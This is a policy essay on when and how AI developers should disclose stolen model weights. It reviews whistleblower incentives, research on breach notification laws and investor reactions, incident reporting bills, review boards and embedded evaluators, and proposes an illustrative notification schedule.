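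The whistleblower in the test case would get nothing from such a scheme, because SB 53 sets no penalty for the provider's silence. A percentage reward can't encourage people to report a danger that is legal. To pay for such reports, a government would have to offer a fixed sum or first make the provider's silence unlawful.

The FRONTIER Act would impose a penalty of up to $1 million for each day a company stayed silent, but it offers whistleblowers no share of that money. If Congress added a reward of 10 to 30 percent, it could come to between $43 million and $129 million after 431 days. The engineer's share could grow by at least $100,000 for every day she waited, which would give her a reason to let the theft stay hidden. The law could avoid this by reducing the reward for anyone who delayed without good reason.

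Beri and Baker also warn against introducing very high penalties and rewards suddenly, because AI companies might then resist other rules, such as audits. They suggest a programme could begin with a few laws and gradually cover more.

### Anonymity and retaliation in a small team

Four of the 30 whistleblowers sought anonymity, and all four had it at first. Chelsea Manning, who leaked to WikiLeaks, and Reality Winner, who leaked to The Intercept, later lost it. The source of the Panama Papers, the leaked records of a law firm that set up offshore companies, remained anonymous. Four cases are far too few to estimate how often anonymity fails.

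Some whistleblowers may have given their names because a public whistleblower is easier to defend, since people can see if her employer punishes her. Others may have been too distressed to plan carefully. In the drug company study, 13 of the 26 whistleblowers reported stress-related health problems, such as panic attacks and insomnia.

Beri and Baker recommend that an AI office accept anonymous tips through a lawyer or an online platform. Anonymity would help an employee who reports something that hundreds of colleagues also know. The engineer in the test case would be easy to identify, so an anonymous channel would protect her only if the office waited before questioning the company, or first found another way it could plausibly have learned of the theft.

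In the 30 cases, between 47 and 77 percent of the whistleblowers also had to overcome a fear of losing social standing. Beri and Baker expect this to be a greater problem in AI, a small industry where researchers at rival companies often know one another. A fired AI researcher would find it harder than a fired accountant to move to an employer that hasn't heard of her, because there are only a few leading developers. Even if a law gives her back pay, it can't make another developer hire her.

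The most common punishment in the sample was harassment, followed by unfair dismissal. A private company whose employees hold a lot of equity could retaliate less visibly by restricting when an employee may sell shares, and a researcher counting dismissals would miss it. The retaliation rate from older industries may therefore be a poor guide to AI companies, even if the true rate is similar.

### Ten recommendations for an AI whistleblower office

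Beri and Baker end with ten recommendations:

1. Pay whistleblowers a large percentage of the penalty.
2. Set penalties high enough to outweigh what a company expects to gain by breaking the law.
3. Ban retaliation, and ideally enforce the ban without waiting for complaints.
4. Offer witness protection in cases that involve threats of violence.
5. Accept anonymous tips.
6. Protect the office's own computers, so that attackers can't find out who reported.
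7. Give the office enough staff and money to process tips well.
8. Publicise the programme through press releases and mandatory training.
9. Build trust, for example through public endorsements by officials and industry leaders.
10. Offer advice to people who are unsure whether they have grounds to report.

The case histories support some of these measures better than others. Fear of retaliation and doubt that anyone would act were both common, which is good evidence for a ban on retaliation and for a well-staffed office. The case for large rewards rests mainly on economic theory, experiments and the SEC's record. At least four of the 30 whistleblowers received death threats, and three of those worked for private companies, so witness protection may be warranted even in a dispute about a computer file.

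The advice service might be the most valuable part for AI workers. An engineer who sees weak controls on model weights may not know whether any law applies, whereas an employee who sees forged invoices knows that someone has broken the law. If the engineer is wrong about the law, she could lose the protection she is counting on. Advisers could tell her whether a law applies before she reports.

Mandatory training would also protect people who want to learn how to report, because no one could tell from attendance who was planning to complain.

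### Whether breach notices reduce identity theft

American states passed their breach notification laws at different times, so researchers can compare states that had a law with states that did not yet have one. *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) used reports of identity theft to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009 and found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1 percent on average.

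An earlier manuscript sets out the method. Romanosky and colleagues divided the eight years into half-years, which gave them 16 observations for each of the 50 states, or 800 in all. They then estimated this equation:

log(identity theft reports) = effect of the law + economic and other controls + state effect + period effect

The state effect removes lasting differences between states such as California and North Dakota. The period effect removes changes that affected the whole country at once, such as a wave of news stories about identity theft. The estimate is then the average change when a state's law took effect, compared with states whose law had not changed. In the manuscript this was a reduction of 5.7 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.7 to 9.8 percent.

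The researchers found no sign that states with more identity theft passed laws sooner. This matters because the result would be misleading if rising identity theft had prompted the laws. They also found that stricter laws worked no better than weaker ones, and that the effect was clearest about a year after a law came into force.

The effect is modest partly because many people ignore the letters. Romanosky and colleagues cite a survey in which 44 percent of identity theft victims had ignored a breach notice. After a breach at the data broker ChoicePoint, fewer than 10 percent of the 163,000 people offered free credit monitoring used it.

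Kesari (2024), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, asked which parts of the laws make a difference. He extended the data to 2020 and used synthetic control, which compares each state that adopted a provision with a combination of other states. The combination is chosen so that its identity theft followed the same path as the state's before the change. The estimated effect is the gap that opens between them afterwards.

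| Provision | Change in identity theft reports |
|---|---|
| Basic duty to notify the people affected | −5.55% |
| Duty to tell the state's Attorney General or a similar regulator | −9.58% |
| Duty to tell credit reporting agencies | −7.71% |
| Fixed time limit for notification | −9.32% |
| Coverage of encrypted data if the thief can decode it | −11.46% |
| Right of consumers to sue | −3.40% |
| No exemption for breaches the company considers low-risk | +4.91% |

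The basic duty has about the same effect as in the older study. Telling a regulator or a credit agency seems to help more, perhaps because both have more expertise and resources than the average consumer. But Kesari can't separate the possible mechanisms, and his averages include states where identity theft rose.

Other researchers got different results. Kesari reports that Sullivan and Maniff, who studied an earlier period with a different statistical method, found the opposite for time limits, encrypted data and the low-risk exemption. Greenwood and Vaaler found that the laws reduced neither breaches nor identity theft. All these researchers rely on victims or companies to report crimes, and many never do. The finding that notices modestly reduce identity theft is plausible but not settled.

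#### Why the benefit may not extend to stolen weights

A breach notice works by telling people to take steps such as freezing their credit. This approach applies directly to chats and account records stolen from an AI provider, though evidence from other industries suggests many customers won't act on the notice.

Users have nothing to change after a theft of weights, so this benefit disappears. Kesari's result for regulators is more relevant, since an authority could investigate, warn other developers and look for signs that someone is using the stolen model. But the result supports reporting to an authority only by analogy, because nobody has practice in preventing harm from a stolen AI model, whereas a regulator told about stolen social security numbers has a familiar crime to look out for.

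The most surprising number in the table is the increase where companies had to announce even low-risk breaches. This result is not evidence for the approach of SB 53, which exempts developers from reporting a theft that has injured nobody. The state breach laws with low-risk exemptions require the company to judge in advance whether a breach is likely to cause harm, and many require an investigation first. Kesari suspects that these investigations, or the security needed to carry them out, may explain the better results. SB 53 requires no such judgement about a theft, and the duty to report begins only after an injury.

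### Whether customers punish a breached company

Supporters of notification laws also hope that companies will improve their security to avoid losing customers. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024) tested this in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, using the American home improvement chain Home Depot. Intruders stole 56 million payment card numbers from the chain in 2014, and the journalist Brian Krebs revealed the breach on 2 September.

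The researchers obtained debit card sales for 302 stores over 20 weeks around that date. Every store belonged to the breached company, so they could not compare its sales with another company's. They reasoned that angry customers could leave more easily if the rival chain Lowe's had a store nearby, and compared the 188 stores that had a Lowe's within three miles with the 114 that did not.

Sales at the two groups of stores changed by about the same amount after the news, so Hydari and colleagues found no evidence that customers had left. They suggest that notification laws may be ineffective if their main purpose is to make companies fear losing revenue.

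The sales estimate is imprecise, however, and given its standard error, a drop of around 16 percent would still be consistent with the data. The estimate for the number of visits is more precise, and rules out a fall of much more than 5 percent. Both estimates measure only the difference between the two groups, so they would not show a cut in spending that was equal among customers everywhere.

Hydari and colleagues mention another study, of a retailer whose breach affected only one sales channel. Customers of that channel spent less there, but many moved to the retailer's other channel, and the effect faded with time. Together the two studies suggest that retail customers' anger is weak or brief.

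An AI provider's business customers could react more strongly, because they entrust it with confidential work and can easily send their requests to a competitor. They would have much less reason to leave after a theft of model weights than after a leak of chats, so fear of losing users would probably not be a provider's main reason for keeping the theft in the test case secret.

### Attacks that companies kept from investors

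Investors may give companies a stronger reason to stay silent about attacks. Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), in *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?*, studied 276 attacks on 156 listed American companies between 2010 and 2015. They classed 143 as disclosed, meaning the company announced the attack no later than outsiders discovered it, and 47 as withheld, meaning the company had known about the attack for at least two days before an outsider discovered it.

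Share prices fell by an average of 0.72 percent in the month after a disclosed attack and by 3.56 percent in the month after outsiders discovered a withheld one. The fall was 4.83 percent for companies that had withheld the attack for at least 14 days. The researchers conclude that companies tend to announce the milder attacks and hide the serious ones.

A company's share price could also fall because investors dislike being deceived. To check, the researchers looked at the companies' own damage estimates and at an index based on the type and number of records stolen. Both also indicated that the withheld attacks were more severe. But the sample includes only the 47 withheld attacks that later became public. Outsiders may find a serious attack more easily than a minor one, so the average attack that stays hidden could be milder than those in the sample.

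#### When silence pays

Amir and colleagues use a model of disclosure to estimate when a manager will speak. Investors who hear nothing can't tell whether there was no attack or a hidden one. They therefore mark the shares down by the average hidden loss multiplied by the probability that the company is hiding something. A manager who wants a high share price will announce an attack only if the announcement would cost less than this markdown. At the point where both choices cost the same:

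probability of hiding = largest loss a manager would disclose ÷ average hidden loss

The average disclosed loss was 0.72 percent. If disclosed losses are spread evenly between zero and the largest one, the largest is twice the average, or 1.44 percent. Dividing that by the average hidden loss of 3.56 percent gives about 40 percent. On this estimate, managers disclose an attack only when investors already believe there is a 40 percent chance that one happened.

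The 40 percent threshold is a rough estimate. If losses are not spread evenly, the calculation shows only that the threshold is at least about 20 percent. The researchers add that some of the 3.56 percent may be a penalty for hiding the attack, in which case the true threshold would be higher than 40 percent. The general prediction that companies benefit more from silence when outsiders are less likely to suspect an attack doesn't depend on the exact figure.

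This fits the test case closely, because investors would have no reason to suspect the theft, so a manager who followed this logic would keep quiet. It fits Anthropic, which now has a public share price, better than OpenAI, which doesn't, although a private company raising money is tempted in much the same way.

Other findings suggest that AI developers are more likely to disclose attacks. The companies that withheld attacks had fewer analysts following them, weaker governance and a lower risk of lawsuits, and the companies that disclosed them were more often in high technology. Listed AI developers attract far more attention than most companies, but analysts can only ask about an attack if they suspect one.

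The model covers managers, but employees with large shareholdings have a similar interest in silence. An engineer with $2 million in shares would lose about $71,000 if the price fell by 3.56 percent. She would lose far more if she were dismissed and forfeited her unvested equity, so fear of retaliation is probably a much stronger reason for her to stay quiet than the fall in the share price.

#### The room for judgement in disclosure rules

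*Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (2018), the researchers' summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, reports that companies most often justify not disclosing an attack by calling it immaterial. The researchers think the true reason is probably the lawsuits that almost automatically follow an announcement. They advised regulators to consider tightening disclosure rules.

In 2023, the SEC began requiring public companies to disclose material cyberattacks under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K. The 2010–2015 data predate that rule, so they can't show whether it reduced secrecy. The rule's weak point is that companies still judge for themselves whether an attack is material, so they can still use the most common excuse for silence in those data, that the attack was immaterial.

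Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) examined whether managers trade their company's shares when they know about a cyberattack that investors don't know about. Managers were less likely to do so where state law clearly required them to report the attack than where disclosure depended on their own judgement. This supports a rule that explicitly requires AI developers to report the theft of model weights, so that executives with valuable shares don't have to decide whether it is important enough to disclose.

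## Proposals for telling the public about an attack

A law that requires a provider to disclose a theft must also specify whom the provider tells, how soon and in how much detail. Executives who want to say nothing have some good arguments, but most of these justify delaying or shortening the notice rather than never giving one.

### The arguments for silence

A public notice can help other attackers if it comes out before the provider has fixed the flaw, even if it doesn't describe the flaw. Hacktron got into OpenAI's code quickly, which suggests how fast a skilled attacker can work. An attacker who heard only that someone had just broken into a provider would know there was a flaw to find, and might find it before the provider fixed it.

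This danger ends once the flaw is repaired, and until then the provider can disclose the theft without revealing the method. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) treat flaws in AI models similarly in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Gavin Newsom requested. They say that companies can publish general details about risks without undermining security, but that the people who can fix a particular vulnerability should hear about it first. They also reject "security through obscurity", the hope that a system will stay safe because attackers don't know how it works.

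A public notice can also reveal to the thief what he has stolen. An intruder who copied several large files may not know which of them is the company's next flagship model, and announcing that one has exceptional hacking skills would raise the price he could ask for it. Repairing the flaw he exploited doesn't help, because he still has the file. The provider can limit the damage by telling the authorities exactly which model he took and telling the public only that it was unreleased, but a hospital or bank preparing for attacks would like to know what the stolen model can do.

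Investigators have a good reason to want silence for a while, because a thief who learns that the company has noticed the theft may destroy evidence or move his copy. Google's silence about Linwei Ding ended with his arrest, but a hacker working for a foreign government may never be arrested, so a delay that lasts until the case is closed could last forever. The delay needs an end date set by someone other than the provider, because executives embarrassed by the attack can always say that investigators need more time.

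The argument about foreign states is the hardest to answer. A state that stole the weights would learn from an announcement that the victim had noticed, and other states would learn that the provider's defences can fail. An announcement could do more harm if American intelligence had learned of the theft by intercepting the thieves' messages, because even one without details might expose the source. Neither a repair nor an arrest would remove that risk, so silence could reasonably last for years in such a case. The government would have to make that decision, however, because a company can't know what its announcement would reveal about intelligence sources.

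Companies also keep quiet to avoid lawsuits, bad publicity or a fall in the share price. These reasons don't go away with time, but they protect the company's interests and do little to justify hiding a danger from everyone else.

### The arguments for telling people

Customers whose data has been attacked need to protect themselves and can't wait for a perfect account of the attack. This argument is very strong for stolen chats and keys, but it barely applies to the test case.

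Other providers may have the same weakness because they buy software from the same suppliers and hire from the same small group of engineers, so a method that worked against one company could well work against another. Bommasani and colleagues describe a related problem with the models themselves, and researchers have reused jailbreaks against many models from different developers.

A provider could warn its main competitors privately, so this is not by itself an argument for telling the public. But a private warning reaches only the companies the provider contacts. It would probably miss a small firm that runs models for others, and it can't reach anyone whose involvement is still unknown, as OpenAI's was after the attack on Hugging Face.

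Voters and regulators can't judge a provider's security without information about it. Bommasani and colleagues noted in 2025 that outsiders could not tell whether leading developers used several basic protections for model weights, including systems for detecting insider threats. A successful theft would be the best available evidence about those protections. The public record contains no confirmed theft of a leading provider's weights, so if a provider is hiding one, lawmakers are deciding how much security to require on the false premise that none has happened.

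This political argument doesn't require speed. Congress would lose little by hearing about a theft in June instead of March, but a great deal by never hearing about it. The reasons for delay are therefore compatible with eventual disclosure, except in the rare case where the announcement would expose an intelligence source. A provider that never wants to disclose an attack has to explain why its reason will still hold after it has fixed the flaw and the investigators have finished.

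### Confidential reports followed by a public summary

The most common proposal is for providers to report incidents confidentially to an authority, which later gives the public some information about them. Bommasani and colleagues say that the designers of such a system must decide which events companies report, what the reports contain, who must file them and who can see them.

They recommend starting with a short, precise list of events, because reporting systems in other fields have sometimes collected so many reports that the important ones were hard to find. A short list can still include theft, so this recommendation does not necessarily support the injury condition in California's SB 53. "Someone copied the weights without permission" is a much clearer test than "someone was injured as a result", which could take investigators months to establish.

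Confidentiality should make companies more candid. Bommasani and colleagues point to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential reports about safety problems. NASA runs it on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration, so pilots don't send their reports directly to the agency that regulates them.

The comparison with aviation has limits. Bommasani and colleagues warn that companies and professionals often ignore even mandatory reporting rules, and that reporting works better for risks that everyone wants to expose. Each provider would like to know how intruders got into a competitor, but would prefer to keep a theft from its own systems secret. The researchers suggest safe harbours, which protect those who report from some of the consequences. For example, a law could stop the authority from using a company's report as evidence when fining it for poor security, provided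 the company reported promptly. The authority could still fine the company on other evidence. A company that hid the theft would not get this protection.

The authority also needs people who can understand the reports. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that handling mandatory cyber incident reports would cost the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, billions of dollars over ten years. A system for a few AI developers would be far smaller, but it would need specialists whom those developers are also trying to hire.

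Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would require developers of designated models to report incidents, including the theft of model weights, to the Secretary of Commerce within seven days of discovery, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. Developers could send a first report and add to it as they learned more. In the gravest cases, such as a serious risk to public safety, the Commerce Department would have 48 hours to tell congressional leaders and the chairs of the relevant committees.

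Telling Congress is a useful middle step. The committee chairs could ask why a provider had not yet told the public, a question that an official bound by confidentiality might not ask. They could also leak what they were told. They would hear of the test case only if the department thought the stolen model was dangerous enough.

The public summary is usually the weakest part of these proposals. Anonymized annual reports work well in aviation, where thousands of people file reports. But only a handful of companies make leading AI models, so if a similar report said that one had been stolen, readers would start guessing which company had been attacked, and investors might sell shares in the wrong one. To avoid this, officials might make the entry so vague that nobody learned anything from it. Naming the company after it had repaired the flaw would be fairer to its competitors and more useful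 to the public.

### Sharing among providers

A provider can warn its competitors within days, without waiting for an official summary. It could tell them which software the intruders exploited, which internet addresses they used and what signs of intrusion to look for in their own logs. It could do this without saying which model the intruders took.

Bommasani and colleagues call for "routing mechanisms" that would send a warning about a flaw to every company that may need to act on it, including data suppliers and firms that build products on a model. They also suggest letting agencies share anonymized findings from confidential reports with other developers. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, announced an agreement to share information about threats and vulnerabilities.

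Companies have reason to withhold news of an attack even from a private group, because a competitor could use news of a theft to win over customers. An official could reduce this risk by removing the victim's name and forwarding only the technical clues. But the group has so few members that security engineers at the other companies could probably still identify the victim by working out who had recently closed its systems for repairs.

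Sharing could also make it easier to leave the public out. Once the government and the other leading providers knew about a theft, each could feel that it had done its duty, even though the public still didn't know. A sharing arrangement helps stop the next attack, but it needs a separate rule for when to tell the public.

### An independent review board

Companies often investigate their own incidents and then decide what to publish. According to SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*, critics think this gives AI companies too much control because the companies have a conflict of interest. An independent board could check and correct a company's account.

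For a few years, the United States had a Cyber Safety Review Board, which brought together officials and experts from private companies. Barnabi writes in *Lawmakers urge DHS to reestablish Cyber Safety Review Board disbanded by Trump* that it was modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. The review board could recommend changes but not order them, and it could not subpoena witnesses or documents.

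Its third review, listed on CISA's *Cyber Safety Review Board Report on Summer 2023 Microsoft Online Exchange Incident*, shows what a board can add. In 2023 hackers linked to China got into email accounts that Microsoft hosted. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone and reached the Commerce Secretary's mailbox, according to Brookings' *Why dismantling the PCLOB and CSRB threatens privacy and national security* (2025). The Board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and blamed a series of security failures at Microsoft. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, accepted responsibility for every issue in the report.

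The Board also found that Microsoft had been slow to correct a false public statement. On 6 September 2023, Microsoft published a blog post about the probable root cause of the intrusion. In November it admitted to the Board that the post was inaccurate, but it did not update the post until 12 March 2024, when the Board was finishing its review, according to the findings quoted in *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack* (Schneier, 2024). The wrong explanation stood for 188 days, and Microsoft knew it was wrong for more than half of that time. A rule that required only a prompt first notice would not have fixed this, so companies also need a duty to correct what they have published.

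In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the Board's members, who were in the early stages of investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that had broken into American phone companies. One dismissed member said the Board had taken a few years to work out how to run an investigation, and a former member, Katie Moussouris, expected any successors to start from scratch (Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025)). Lawmakers including Senator Mark Warner have asked the Department of Homeland Security to bring the Board back.

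Senator Ed Markey's Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act, introduced in September 2026, would create a stronger version. The board's five members could subpoena evidence and would have to publish their findings and recommendations, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*. The board would not regulate anyone. It would also run a voluntary, anonymized system for organisations and individuals to report near misses, the attacks that almost caused serious harm. In November, lawmakers from both parties also proposed a cyber and AI review board, according to DiMolfetta's *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (2026).

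Creating the board by statute would give it more protection than its predecessor had, but perhaps not enough. Under Markey's bill, the President would appoint the five members and the Senate would confirm them. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board has the same structure, and according to Brookings, President Trump left it without a quorum by firing its Democratic members.

A board is also slow. The Microsoft review came out in 2024, many months after the intrusion, so customers who needed a warning had to get it elsewhere. A board can investigate only the incidents it hears about. Subpoenas would help it obtain the transfer logs in the test case, but someone would first have to tell it about the transfer. The engineer might be able to do so through the near-miss system, although a successful theft doesn't really fit that category.

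The new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House might act sooner. Lau and colleagues report that it has more than two dozen members from both parties and plans to assess the causes of AI failures and breaches as they happen, using its members' contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies. This could get a quick answer from a cooperative company, but it is a poor substitute for a board with the power to demand evidence.

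### A public database of incidents

A database lets people compare incidents over time. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs the AI Incidents Monitor, which uses a machine learning model to find AI incidents in news reports and compile information about their effects. Bommasani and colleagues cite it as an example of a system that reaches a broad audience, but note that it relies mostly on the press.

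A database built from news reports can't reveal a theft that no journalist has heard of. Bommasani and colleagues propose combining mandatory reports from developers with voluntary ones from users. Users could add a lot of information about harmful answers or faulty products, but disclosure in the test case would depend entirely on the mandatory reports.

The most useful entry for a theft would be short. It could give the company, the kind of material taken, the general cause, and the dates when the intrusion began, the company discovered it and the public heard. Researchers could then check whether companies were becoming quicker to disclose, which nobody can do reliably from the cases that happen to reach the press. An authority could hold each entry back until the company had repaired the flaw, then release it automatically so that nobody had to decide whether to publish.

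### Evaluators inside the company

In the second half of 2026 the leading providers began letting outside safety organisations work in their offices. These embedded evaluators could find out about an attack without waiting for the company to report it. How much they can tell the public depends on their contracts.

METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026 to examine its system for monitoring AI agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary on 22 October, 72 days after the work ended. OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information from the summary. According to Mint, METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of METR's findings. Readers therefore can't tell how important the missing findings are.

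OpenAI had a legitimate reason to withhold some details, because the evaluators had found ways to get round its safeguards and a full description could have shown an attacker how to do it. OpenAI says it has since fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. Once someone has confirmed them, this reason should no longer apply to those flaws. A contract could give each redaction an expiry date, after which the company would have to publish the text or give a new reason for withholding it.

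Later agreements gave evaluators more freedom to talk about what the company had removed.

| Arrangement | What the company may withhold | What the evaluators may say about it |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July to August 2026 | Sensitive information | They could not independently disclose the redactions |
| METR at Anthropic, announced in October 2026 | Narrowly defined passages, with no veto over METR's findings | METR may publicly question a redaction without revealing the text |
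| Apollo Research at OpenAI, announced in November 2026 | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable | Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions |

CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms at Anthropic. Thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes those for Apollo, a non-profit-style safety evaluator that works on deceptive behaviour in models.

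At Anthropic, one of these evaluators, METR, might have told the public about a theft like the one in the test case. Six METR employees have access roughly equal to that of the company's own risk assessment teams, and METR may publish findings about incidents and company practices as well as risks. But legally privileged information is off limits, and if lawyers ran the response to a theft, the company could claim privilege over many of the most revealing records.

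It is less likely at OpenAI. On 16 November 2026 the company signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo, but thezvi points out that none of them is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. METR had asked to analyse internal incidents, but OpenAI gave it the narrower task of looking for misbehaviour by a model in one large training run.

Suppose the engineer worked at OpenAI and told Apollo's staff about the theft. Apollo could not publish what an employee had said unless OpenAI formally attested to it or Apollo established it independently. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited Apollo's conclusions. A careful reader might suspect a problem but would not learn that anyone had stolen a model. The engineer would have risked her job without legal protection.

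Providers have good reasons for some of these limits. Evaluators who see a provider's designs could later work for a competitor, and a rule against publishing staff conversations protects colleagues from careless or malicious gossip. But providers choose their evaluators and can decline to renew an agreement. METR has proposed that providers let evaluators interview staff privately, publish promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access. Those terms would help most if a law or an outside body required them, because a provider with something to hide is the least likely to agree voluntarily.

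### A schedule for the test case

The proposals work better together. Suppose the provider discovers the theft on Monday 1 March 2027. The last column of the table shows which steps come from a published source and which are only illustrations.

| When | Who hears | What the notice says | What it leaves out | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First day, by 2 March | The FBI and the provider's full board | Someone appears to have copied the weights of an unreleased model; when it happened; staff are preserving the logs | Guesses about the culprit | Illustration |
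| First week, by 8 March | The Commerce Department | Which model the intruders took, its most dangerous known abilities, and whether they may still be inside | Training methods and the model's design | Deadline and later additions from Moran's bill; contents are an illustration |
| First week, by 8 March | Other providers and the supplier of any faulty software | The weakness and the signs of an intrusion to look for | The victim's name and what the intruders took | Early warning and anonymized sharing from Bommasani and colleagues; timing is an illustration |
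| First month, by 31 March | The public, including customers | Someone stole an unreleased model; the date; whether customer data was involved; which authorities know | The method, the model's design and any suspect | Illustration |
| Within 30 days of the repair, and by 30 May at the latest | The public | How the intruders got in, what the provider changed and what it got wrong earlier | Details that would still work against companies that have not finished their repairs | Order of notices from Bommasani and colleagues; deadlines are an illustration |

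The notice of 31 March could be two paragraphs long. The thief would learn from it that the company had detected him, but after a month the investigators would have copied the logs and might already have searched for him. It would not help a new attacker much, because it would leave out how the theft happened. If the provider found before the notice that the thief had also taken chats or passwords, it would have to tell the affected customers at once.

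Only the US Attorney General, not the provider, could approve a delay. The grounds and time limits would be the same as for a listed company that wants to postpone announcing a cyberattack. This example applies those rules to an unlisted AI developer. The first delay would last until 30 April and a second until 30 May. A final delay, allowed only for national security, would end on 29 July, 150 days after the discovery. The technical account would be delayed at least as long as the first notice.

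The schedule could let a federal judge extend the delay past 29 July, but only if an intelligence source were still in danger. Each extension would last 90 days, and the judge would first hear the government's reasons in private. The intelligence committees in Congress would know about each extension. This process would be slow and annoying for the government, partly on purpose, because an easier exception could become the usual route.

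Some notices will be wrong. The provider might announce a theft on 31 March and discover in April that the large transfer was a badly labelled backup. It would have suffered needless embarrassment, but it could publish a correction. Microsoft's long delay in correcting a blog post suggests a further rule, also an illustration, that a provider must correct a published statement within five business days of learning it is wrong.

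If the schedule became law, and 31 March passed with no notice and no approved delay, the engineer could also report a specific violation to the authorities without having to prove how dangerous the stolen model was. The provider should tell every employee who knows about the theft when the public notice is due, whether a delay has been approved, and when that delay ends. Otherwise the engineer might mistake a lawful delay for a cover-up and go to a newspaper when the FBI was close to catching the thief.
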